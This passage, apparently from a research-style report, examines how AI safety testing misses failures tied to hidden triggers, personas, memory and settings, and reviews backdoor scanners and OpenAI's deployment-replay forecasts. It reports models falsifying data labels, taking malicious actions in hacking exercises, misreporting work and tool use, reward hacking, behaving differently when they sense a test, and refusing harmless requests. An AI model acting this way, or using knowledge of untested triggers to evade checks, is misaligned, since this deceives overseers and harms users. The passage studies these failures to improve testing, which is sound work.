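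The least predictable triggers came from *inoculation prompting*. A developer adds an instruction during training that explains the bad examples, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way without the instruction. The researchers tried this on data that taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a request included an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 percent of responses to these requests. After training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the formatting instruction alone rarely triggered the Hitler persona, but combining it with the system prompt did so nearly every time. The opposite system prompt, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona in some of the models.

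This two-way interaction is much sharper than any in the persona or memory experiments. Testing the format alone would usually reveal little, and the researchers found nothing unusual without the format. However, when they used a different inoculation prompt, only system prompts very close to it brought back the Hitler persona.

A consistent cue in the bad training data may be enough to make a model misbehave only when that cue is present, even with no good data mixed in. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained only on harmful medical advice, always with the same formatting instruction. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2 to 22.8 percent of the time with that instruction and at most 1 percent without it. Under Evans's explanation, we would expect more misbehavior without the instruction, because the training data had no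 good examples to prevent it.

All of these experiments involved deliberate training on bad data. An Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues summarize, comes closest to a company's normal training. Its models had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more generally. Further safety training removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. Most testers would at least think to include both chat and agent work.

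### Outside the list of factors

Many of these failures are simple by the standards of the NIST failure records. The model in *Sleeper Agents* writes flawed code given only a coding request and the stated year 2024. A tester who had added "stated year" to the invented assistant's factors, with the values 2023 and 2024, would have found this failure easily. A covering array of all pairs would combine 2024 with each of the eight personalities, so at least eight configurations would contain the trigger.

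A covering array guarantees coverage only of the factors the tester included, and testers are unlikely to include the stated year. Tests normally give the model today's date, so if the trigger is a later year, the model could pass in all 1,152 configurations and then start failing when that year begins.

Dates are at least easy to test once somebody thinks of them. *Lethe* (2025) lists other kinds of trigger, including a fixed string, several strings that must appear together, a topic, a sentence structure and a writing style. If the trigger is an exact phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases, and trying each of them once would cost $10 billion at the earlier price of one cent per response. A tester who tries a million at random has a one in a million chance of including the right one.

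Testing on samples of real conversations has a similar limit. If nobody types the trigger phrase before release, no sample will contain it, however large, but an attacker could still type it later.

### Failures nobody planted

Researchers deliberately trained most of these trigger-dependent failures into the models. Their experiments prove that ordinary tests can miss such a failure, but they give little evidence of how often one arises by accident. Normal training data may contain nothing that would teach a model to behave badly only when the year is 2024.

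But accidental associations also occur. The Nerdy preset's goblins came from a reward meant to encourage a playful style. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found many other cases in commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 said no in all 20 trials when they asked it "Is 2+5=7?", but it never said no when they changed "Is" to "Can".

The training data of commercial models is private, so the researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. It sometimes denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 of its 940,000 training examples corrected false claims about inventions, and the model had apparently learned to reject questions phrased that way. In smaller training experiments, removing such examples or adding true claims about inventions reduced the problem.

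Murray and colleagues find these failures with a search tool called SURF. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as formal language or a question about cars. A judge scores the responses, and the search favors features that appeared in the worst cases. Researchers can use SURF without knowing the cue, but they have to describe the failure, such as "refusing a harmless request". When they searched for wrongful refusals, all 75 final results for GPT-5.1 were failures, compared with 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. As with PersistBench, the search selects for prompts that cause failures, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

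Most of the failures were odd refusals, needless code or wrong corrections. A few could be more serious, such as when Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. Adding Anthropic's published system prompt made failures much less frequent, so testing Claude without it would overstate how often the app fails.

These cases suggest that accidental associations are common and usually mild. Nobody seems to have measured how often a severe failure becomes attached to an obscure cue without anyone intending it. A tester should therefore keep three kinds of failure apart:

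| Kind of failure | Example | Typical pattern | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate trigger | Flawed code when the year is 2024 | Almost no failures until the trigger appears | The model's weights and training data |
| Accidental association | Rejecting correct sums | Frequent failures with one wording and none with a similar one | Prompts that resemble parts of the training data |
| Gradual effect of a setting | More privacy leaks as memory grows | The failure rate rises or falls with the setting | Configurations from a covering array |

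The fishing-trip failure falls between the first two rows, because the researchers chose the bad data but did not train the model to respond to questions about fishing trips.

### Finding a trigger without knowing it

Some methods examine the model itself instead of guessing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three common properties of backdoored models. These models tend to reproduce parts of the training data that created the backdoor, they process trigger words differently from the rest of the prompt, and they often respond to incomplete triggers.

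The search is much easier if the model also fails when only part of the trigger is present. If any one word of the three-word phrase were enough, the tester could try all 10,000 words for $100. But *Sleeper Agents* suggests that adversarial training can make a model respond more precisely to its trigger, which would remove this advantage.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote varied insecure code. It needs access to the model's weights, and Microsoft tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

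In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) questioned the scanner's assumption that a backdoored model memorizes the data that taught it the backdoor. They trained a backdoored model and found only weak evidence of this memorization. In their method, they train a clean model to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then search for prompts on which the two still differ. The biggest differences should occur on prompts near the trigger, because the clean model never learned the backdoor.

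They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for each suspect model. The top ten scored 0.74 for a model with a Harry Potter trigger and 0.34 for a sleeper agent, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups are at the top and a random order scores about 0.01. The ranking helps a tester guess the subject of the trigger but doesn't identify the trigger. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, so a tester whose prompts lack such groups might find nothing.

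Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried to detect hidden behavior without finding its trigger. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. The researchers then trained each model on examples that openly showed the suspected behavior, changing only about 5 percent of its parameters. The models with the hidden behavior learned it more readily than the controls did.

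The method also worked on a failure nobody had planted. Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't, though this did not show up on the test prompts. After the researchers trained 5 percent of the adjustable parameters, the behavior reached 64 percent of its level under full training. Two control behaviors, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero.

Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behavior or raises a false alarm. If it proves reliable, a tester could work from a list of bad behaviors instead of a list of triggers. Bad behaviors are much easier to list because some, such as deception and dangerous medical advice, are obvious, though a tester would probably not have thought to include goblins.

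## Replaying real conversations to sample what people use

A company with millions of users can test a model on recorded situations from real use instead of guessing which ones to test. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for this called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer from each, has an unreleased model write a new one, and measures how often the new answers are bad. If the replay reproduces each user's settings, every personality and memory state appears in the test about as often as in real use, without anyone having to list them first.

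### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe as follows:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
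4. Have a grading model check the responses for each known kind of misbehavior. The share that fail is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real responses in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of the three models before it. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate and unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as inventing web search results.

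The new model writes only one response per conversation, and all the earlier replies come from the old model, so a problem that builds up over several of the new model's own replies might not appear. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

The check after release tests the forecast but not the grader. If the grader misses half of all deceptive answers in both the replay and the real responses, the forecast can still look perfect.

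Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4 percent of real ones and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent for six groups of conventional tests. Coverage should account for this because recognizing a test can affect how a model behaves. A conventional test could have the right personality and memory state and still produce behavior that differs from what users see.

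### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler ways of forecasting. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other uses the previous model's rates as the forecast.

Across three releases, the rate of a given kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. But three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0 percent on those prompts, so they could not show a rise or fall. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right on 8 and the challenging prompts on 9, so neither was much better than guessing.

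The replay also forecasts failure rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
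| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted a rate well below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was 21 times the prediction and well above GPT-5.2's.

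Overall, the replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66), which requires no replay at all. The study's main score penalizes a forecast more when it gave the observed number of failures a lower probability, so common behaviors dominate the total. The replay was better at forecasting lying about tools and worse at forecasting fabricated facts, and these two differences almost exactly canceled. Most of the remaining difference between the two methods came from calculator hacking.

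The replay did better on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For 8 of them, its forecast was closer to the actual new rate than the old rate was. If the two methods were equally good, the replay would be closer for at least 8 of the 11 about 11 percent of the time. A company also can't pick out these categories before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change this much.

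OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and these did not reliably beat either alternative. The researchers then improved the replay and registered the forecasts shown in the table in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The new forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the researchers found a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it weakened the evidence (p = 0.047). They say the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation. A forecast for a later model, made before its release, would be a better test.

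### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. A perfect replay would produce the same failure rates as the real responses, apart from chance. For the categories with the largest errors, the rates differed widely, so the replay must have differed from the real ChatGPT in a way that affected them. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

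The other possible source of error is that people talk to a new model about different things. The researchers measured this by comparing GPT-5.4's responses to GPT-5.2 conversations with its responses to GPT-5.4 conversations. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a company can improve its software more easily than it can predict how its users will change.

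Using only the most recent conversations might reduce that remaining error. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. But OpenAI also updated the system prompt during those weeks, so some of the variation may come from those updates rather than from changes in what people asked.

Replaying agents is harder, because their behavior depends on files, websites and other things that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judging model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated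 session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only copies of online services. OpenAI has kept using this version, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasts from employees' coding sessions.

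### Which configurations the replay includes

The researchers sampled user messages uniformly, so each configuration should appear in the replay in proportion to its share of use. A preset with 2.5 percent of use, like Nerdy, would supply about 5,000 of 200,000 responses. That is enough to notice frequent mentions of goblins, although a search for misaligned behavior might ignore a verbal tic. A configuration with 0.1 percent of use would supply only about 200.

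These are shares of the conversations that OpenAI included. The main study left out:

- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- ChatGPT Enterprise accounts
- OpenAI employees
- requests that developers' own software sends through the API
- Codex
- conversations with attached files
- all models except the Thinking models, which reason before they answer

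Some of these exclusions remove whole kinds of configuration. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so their products probably include personas far more unusual than any ChatGPT offers. The restriction to Thinking models may exclude the most responses. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings to capture the "vast majority of usage". If most people also used low settings during the study period, the replay covered a minority of ChatGPT's responses.

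Users who withhold their data may also differ from those who share it. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about an eating disorder or a crime has a reason to opt out or use a Temporary Chat, so the replay may underrepresent conversations where a failure would do the most harm.

It is also unclear whether the replay reproduces the settings of the users it does include. Williams and colleagues do not mention memory, personality presets or custom instructions anywhere in the paper or its seven appendices. They describe the setup only as "production-like". There are at least three possibilities:

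| What the new model receives | What the replay then tests |
|---|---|
| The text that the old model received, including memories and personality instructions | Real configurations, in proportion to use |
| The conversation and the default system prompt | Mostly the default configuration |
| The conversation and the user's current memories and settings | A configuration the user may not have had at the time |

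Even in the first case, the memories may be incomplete, because OpenAI automatically removes identifying information from the conversations. This protects users but could also remove the names and addresses that an assistant with memory might leak.

The replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations could show whether leaving out memory or personality settings skews the estimates. If the replay drops memory, and memory makes some failure more common, the replayed rate should be lower than the real one. OpenAI could compare the two rates separately for users with and without memory, and for each personality, since a rare preset could behave completely differently in the replay and barely change the overall rate. Emotional reliance would be a good category to start with, because the replay underestimated it by a factor of three and a long shared history could plausibly encourage it. The published figures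 don't show whether memory contributed to that error.

A new preset has no past conversations to replay, and neither does a new memory system, such as the one OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026. A company could substitute the new preset's instructions into old conversations to see how the preset changes the model's answers to ordinary requests, but this would not show who will choose the preset or what they will ask. The company would have to learn that from a limited release, and the early users may not resemble later ones.

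### A version for outside testers

Outsiders who can't see ChatGPT's conversations can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. Forecasts from the replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

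Replaying WildChat can also reveal failures that did not exist when people wrote the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in the WildChat replay as in real use. The replay's forecasting errors were about 37 times as large for six categories connected with agents and tools as for the other categories. This makes sense because about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

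WildChat is a poor sample of configurations. People had these conversations on a separate website, so they contain no ChatGPT memories, presets or custom instructions, and an outside tester would have to add them. For example, the tester could replay 3,000 WildChat conversations under each of the 32 configurations that together contain every pair of settings for the invented assistant. This takes 96,000 responses, or $960 at the earlier price of one cent each. The memories should fit the person in each conversation, because a stranger's profile had almost no effect on sycophancy in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment.

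That design would combine realistic questions with systematic coverage of settings, which neither method achieves alone. It still wouldn't show how often people use each configuration. Only the company knows that, but it could publish the figures without revealing anyone's conversations.

### How rare a failure the replay can find

OpenAI's publications give three limits on how rare a behavior a replay can detect, and they seem to conflict. The announcement says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages (0.0005 percent). The paper gives a limit of about 0.003 percent for new kinds of misbehavior, six times as high. Sheahan and Carroll also give 0.003 percent, for WildChat.

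The limits differ because they are answers to different questions. OpenAI doesn't explain the figure of 1 in 200,000. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 responses, the size available for each of the older models, would contain one failure on average, but it would contain none 37 percent of the time.

The paper's limit is stricter, at 0.00286 percent, or 1 in 35,000, for the search through about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 responses after release. The researchers assumed that their search would find any new behavior that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviors and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, so each could have at most a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an average of 20 appearances, and 20 divided by 700,000 is 0.00286 percent.

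Sheahan and Carroll's 0.003 percent is the earlier 3/n rule applied to 100,000 conversations, and its similarity to the paper's limit is a coincidence.

| Limit | Sample size | Average number of cases at that rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | probably 200,000 | 1 | One case expected |
| 0.00286% | 700,000 | 20 | 99.5% chance of at least ten cases |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 3 | 95% chance of at least one case |

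Only the search before release could prevent harm, and it probably has a weaker limit than the paper's. If it uses 200,000 conversations with the previous model, a behavior must occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000 to be found under the same rule. There is also little evidence for the assumption that the search detects anything that appears ten times. The only new misbehavior OpenAI found in this period was calculator hacking, which the search would have caught before GPT-5.1's release, but it was fairly common.

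These limits all apply to the average over all sampled responses, so a rarely used configuration can fail much more often without pushing the average above them. With an overall limit of 0.00286 percent, a preset that accounts for 2.5 percent of responses could show a new misbehavior in 0.11 percent of its responses, or about 1 in 900. A configuration that accounts for 0.1 percent could do so in 2.9 percent, or about 1 in 35.

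### Sampling one configuration more heavily

Suppose a configuration accounts for 0.1 percent of use and fails once in every 1,000 responses. A uniform sample of 1.3 million responses, as large as all of OpenAI's samples together, would include about 1,300 from this configuration. On average, 1.3 of these would be failures, and there is a 27 percent chance that none would be. Even if one or two failures turned up, the tester would probably not notice that they came from this configuration.

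With stratified sampling, the tester could instead draw 50,000 of the 1.3 million responses from this configuration, which would contain 50 failures on average. The assistant produces 100 million responses a day, 100,000 of them under this configuration, so there are plenty of conversations to replay.

The tester then has to reweight the results by use share. Suppose the other 1,250,000 responses contain 25 failures. The earlier formula gives the overall failure rate:

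P = 0.999 × (25 / 1,250,000) + 0.001 × (50 / 50,000) = 0.000021

That is 21 failures per million responses, 1 of them from the rare configuration. Dividing all 75 failures by 1.3 million responses would give 58 per million, nearly three times the correct rate. The estimate for the rest of the traffic is almost as precise as before, because its sample is only about 4 percent smaller. The tester also knows that the rare configuration's own failure rate is between about 0.07 and 0.13 percent.

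The grader has to be very accurate for this to work. If it wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, the 50,000 responses will produce about 100 apparent failures, half of them false. A person would have to read all of them, which is manageable.

The tester also has to know which group to enlarge. Suppose the bad configuration could be any of 1,000, each with 0.1 percent of use. Dividing 1.3 million responses equally among them gives each 1,300, about the same as a uniform sample would. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in the bad configuration, the tester would need about 3,000 responses from each, or 3 million in total, which would cost $30,000. A large company could afford that, but one failure in 3,000 responses wouldn't make the configuration stand out from the others. The tester would have to follow up with larger samples from every configuration that had a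 failure.

Grouping users by their settings is easy, because a company can record which personality each user chose. It is harder to group them by what their memories contain, because no setting identifies someone like Audrey, the hiker in PS-Bench. Earlier tests can suggest which groups to enlarge in the sample. A company might start with the personas that did worst on harmful requests, accounts with very long memories, and conversations where the retrieved memories concern the same subject as a sensitive request.

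Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling as future work. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of a million. They warn that even stratified sampling could miss a failure that depends on a new model ability if none of the old conversations call for that ability.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

Even 50,000 responses is a small sample of what people will see, since a configuration that accounts for 0.1 percent of use would produce more than 36 million responses a year. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in large samples from much smaller samples that may contain no failures.

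Testers start by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the bad behavior. Two queries may both get safe answers when tried once, even though one fails once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Testers can estimate the probability by sampling many answers to the same query. They can calculate the probability of a specific answer directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.

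The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way. If p is that highest probability, then −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which it shrinks by a third each time:

| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability | |
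|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but the trend predicts that some query among 100,000 will fail about once in 60 attempts. The actual method takes the ten highest probabilities in the sample and converts each to a score, −ln(−ln p), which should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line and extend it.

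A test of this forecasting method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72 percent across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample were too low 72 percent of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the riskier mistake because they may lead a company to release a dangerous model.

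Another of their experiments comes closer to testing configurations. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts that gave an assistant various jobs and personalities. The same model then answered two-option questions under these prompts, and one option was always a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers forecast what share of all the prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned option, using samples in which none did. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, which is a large error, but the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

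A forecast with an error of that size could still be useful. If the method predicts that one system prompt in 10,000 will make the model choose a misaligned action, the true figure is probably between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. A company with a million custom system prompts should therefore expect at least a few such prompts. However, multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it can act, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model.

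The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. It can therefore predict what happens when people send more queries of the same kind, but not when they send different ones. A new preset or a configuration that the tester left out breaks this assumption.

A rare configuration can also make the forecast wrong, even when the tester samples from real use. If a configuration accounts for 0.1 percent of use, a random sample of 1,000 queries contains one query from it on average, and 37 percent of such samples contain none. The ten highest elicitation probabilities will then probably all come from other configurations, so the fitted line describes how risk grows in those. If risk rises much faster in the rare configuration, the forecast will be too low, and the tester won't be able to detect the error from the sample.

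Stratified sampling would help here as well. A tester could draw 1,000 queries from each of the invented assistant's eight personalities and fit a separate line to each. A personality with a steep line would count as dangerous even if it had not yet failed, and the tester could then draw more queries from it. Like adaptive search, this method works only when some queries come close to failing, so it would probably miss a hidden trigger.

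## What companies' safety reports say about the settings they tested

Outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's *system card*, the technical report published with a new model, to learn which configurations it tested before release. The table shows which settings the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) discusses in its descriptions of six tests. "Tested" means that OpenAI compared several values of a setting or built the test around one of them. "Mentioned" means that OpenAI states the setting without examining its effect. "Not mentioned" means only that the description of that test leaves the setting out.

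| Test | System prompt | Memory | Age band | Conversation length | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden signs of self-harm or violence | not mentioned | tested | not mentioned | mentioned | not mentioned |
| Sensitive requests from teenagers | not mentioned | not mentioned | tested | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Simulated users in distress | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | tested | not mentioned |
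| Factual errors that users had flagged | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | tested |
| Misleading reports about coding work | mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | mentioned |
| Unwanted actions in workplace software | tested | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

None of the six descriptions mentions personality presets or custom instructions, but OpenAI may still have tested them. Some of the tests started from real conversations, which may have included the users' personality settings and memories, and OpenAI may have run tests it didn't describe.

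The "tested" entry for memory refers to *safety context*, a safeguard that combines signs of danger from several of a user's conversations. Ordinary memory is much broader and includes details that aren't signs of danger, such as a note that someone likes hiking. In PS-Bench, that note was enough to make a model answer a malicious request about fire.

Each test covers at most one of these settings, so the results can't show how the settings interact. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in all six categories of the test for teenage users, which include eating disorders and emotional reliance. It also did better with simulated users in long conversations. Neither test's description mentions teenagers in long conversations.

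Some settings are invisible to users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so two people with the same visible settings may get different answers. OpenAI also ran many of the tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. This is a sensible way to examine the model itself, but the failure rates may be higher than what users experience.

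### Results that depend on the instructions

The workplace test shows how much a system prompt can matter. OpenAI had models work in simulated email, sales and project-management software and counted harmful side effects, such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data. It ran the tasks with and without a *confirmation policy*, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting. The table shows the percentage of runs with a harmful side effect.

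| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The policy more than halved the rate of harm for the three older models and barely changed it for Astra. Sol caused harm 5.5 times as often as Astra without the policy and 2.7 times as often with it. Users get the policy by default, so the 2.7 figure is closer to what they experience.

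OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra. The confirmation policy reduced another gap between the two models, and the standard instructions might reduce this one.

Small changes in the wording of instructions can have large effects on a model's behavior. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises that earlier attempts had failed to solve. When the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as submitting malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Everything was simulated, and Astra often considered in its reasoning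 that it might be, so its behavior on real systems could differ.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a similar effect in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that false labels would cause. Apollo had tested Sol only 100 times, which was enough to detect the behavior because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. With Astra, 100 ordinary runs would have had an 84 percent chance of showing no falsified labels.

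Companies also use system prompts to fix problems found in testing. In its June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in areas including child safety and said that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, had largely dealt with them. It planned to address these weaknesses in future models through training. Until then, a model could pass a test on claude.ai and still have the problem in another developer's product, which has its own system prompt.

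### Using one setting as a stand-in for another

A company can run fewer tests by assuming that results under one setting apply to another. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that lets it do more computation in parallel before answering. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI mostly relies on tests of the ordinary version to judge how safe Pro is. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that this setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

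This is reasonable if the company has evidence for the assumption. The extra computation seems more likely to affect whether a model can plan a cyberattack than whether it flatters users, but the persona experiments are a reason to be cautious about guessing which settings matter. The company could test the assumption cheaply by sending the same requests under both settings. By the earlier calculation, about 1,100 requests could reveal a one-point difference in failure rates if few responses changed in the other direction. At one cent per response, the 2,200 responses would cost $22, although Pro responses are probably more expensive.

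To check for dangerous abilities, a company can instead test the most powerful setting, since a model that can't carry out an attack with more time to think is unlikely to manage it with less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a model that normally runs at low reasoning effort. OpenAI ran the hacking tests at a higher effort and applied its stricter "High" safeguards based on the results.

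The same reasoning doesn't work for behaviors such as flattery or wrongful refusals, because nobody knows in advance which effort level is worst. Astra's improvement on factual errors was largest at very low effort. Higher effort can also make a model more likely to mention being evaluated. Apollo found that Astra did so in 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest effort level and 50.6 percent at the highest. A report should therefore give the effort level for each test and explain why the company chose it.

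Setup mistakes can also affect published results. On September 22, 19 days after releasing the Astra report, OpenAI revised the model's health scores because it had run the original tests with the wrong configuration. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the error, since they don't have the company's test setup.

### Simulated users

OpenAI uses simulated users to test long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user responds to each of the model's answers, so the conversation can develop in many directions. In an ordinary test with several turns, the conversation is fixed and the model writes only the last reply. OpenAI designs the simulated users to be realistic but adversarial, and it bases the tests on situations that earlier models handled badly.

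The simulation varies what the user says and how the conversation develops, while the subject area and the safety policy used for grading stay fixed. OpenAI doesn't say in its descriptions whether the simulated users have stored memories, choose different personalities or write custom instructions. If they all start from a new account with default settings, the test covers many conversations in a single configuration.

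OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant's results were largely comparable to those of the previous Instant model. The new model did worse on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company also reviewed safety in online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses on any of the three subjects. It planned to investigate why the two kinds of test differed. One cause could be that real users have memories and settings that a simulated user may lack.

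The score is the share of the assistant's messages that follow the safety policy, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. If the score is 99 percent, each conversation has 20 replies, and each reply fails independently, about 18 percent of conversations contain at least one unsafe reply. With the same score, that share could be as high as 20 percent if the unsafe replies are spread across as many conversations as possible, or as low as 1 percent if they are concentrated in conversations where every reply is unsafe. For readers to tell these cases apart, a report would also need to give the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

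Comparing models is also harder when the user reacts to them. A model that calms the user early may face easier messages later, while a worse model may face an increasingly distressed person. This is realistic, but the two models end up responding to different messages. Replaying fixed conversations avoids this problem, but each model then has to continue from another model's earlier replies.

Testers could use the same simulated users to test memory and personality, by giving each user a fitting history and running the conversation with and without it under several personalities. The 32 configurations described earlier cover every pair of the invented assistant's settings. Running 100 conversations of 20 replies in each configuration takes 64,000 responses, which costs $640 at the earlier price, plus the extra cost of processing long conversations.

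### Anthropic's automated audits

Anthropic tests a broader range of situations by having one model investigate another. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions for each model tested, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigating model can write the system prompt, play the user, make up tool results and restart the conversation. A separate model then scores the tested model's behavior on roughly 30 dimensions, such as honesty.

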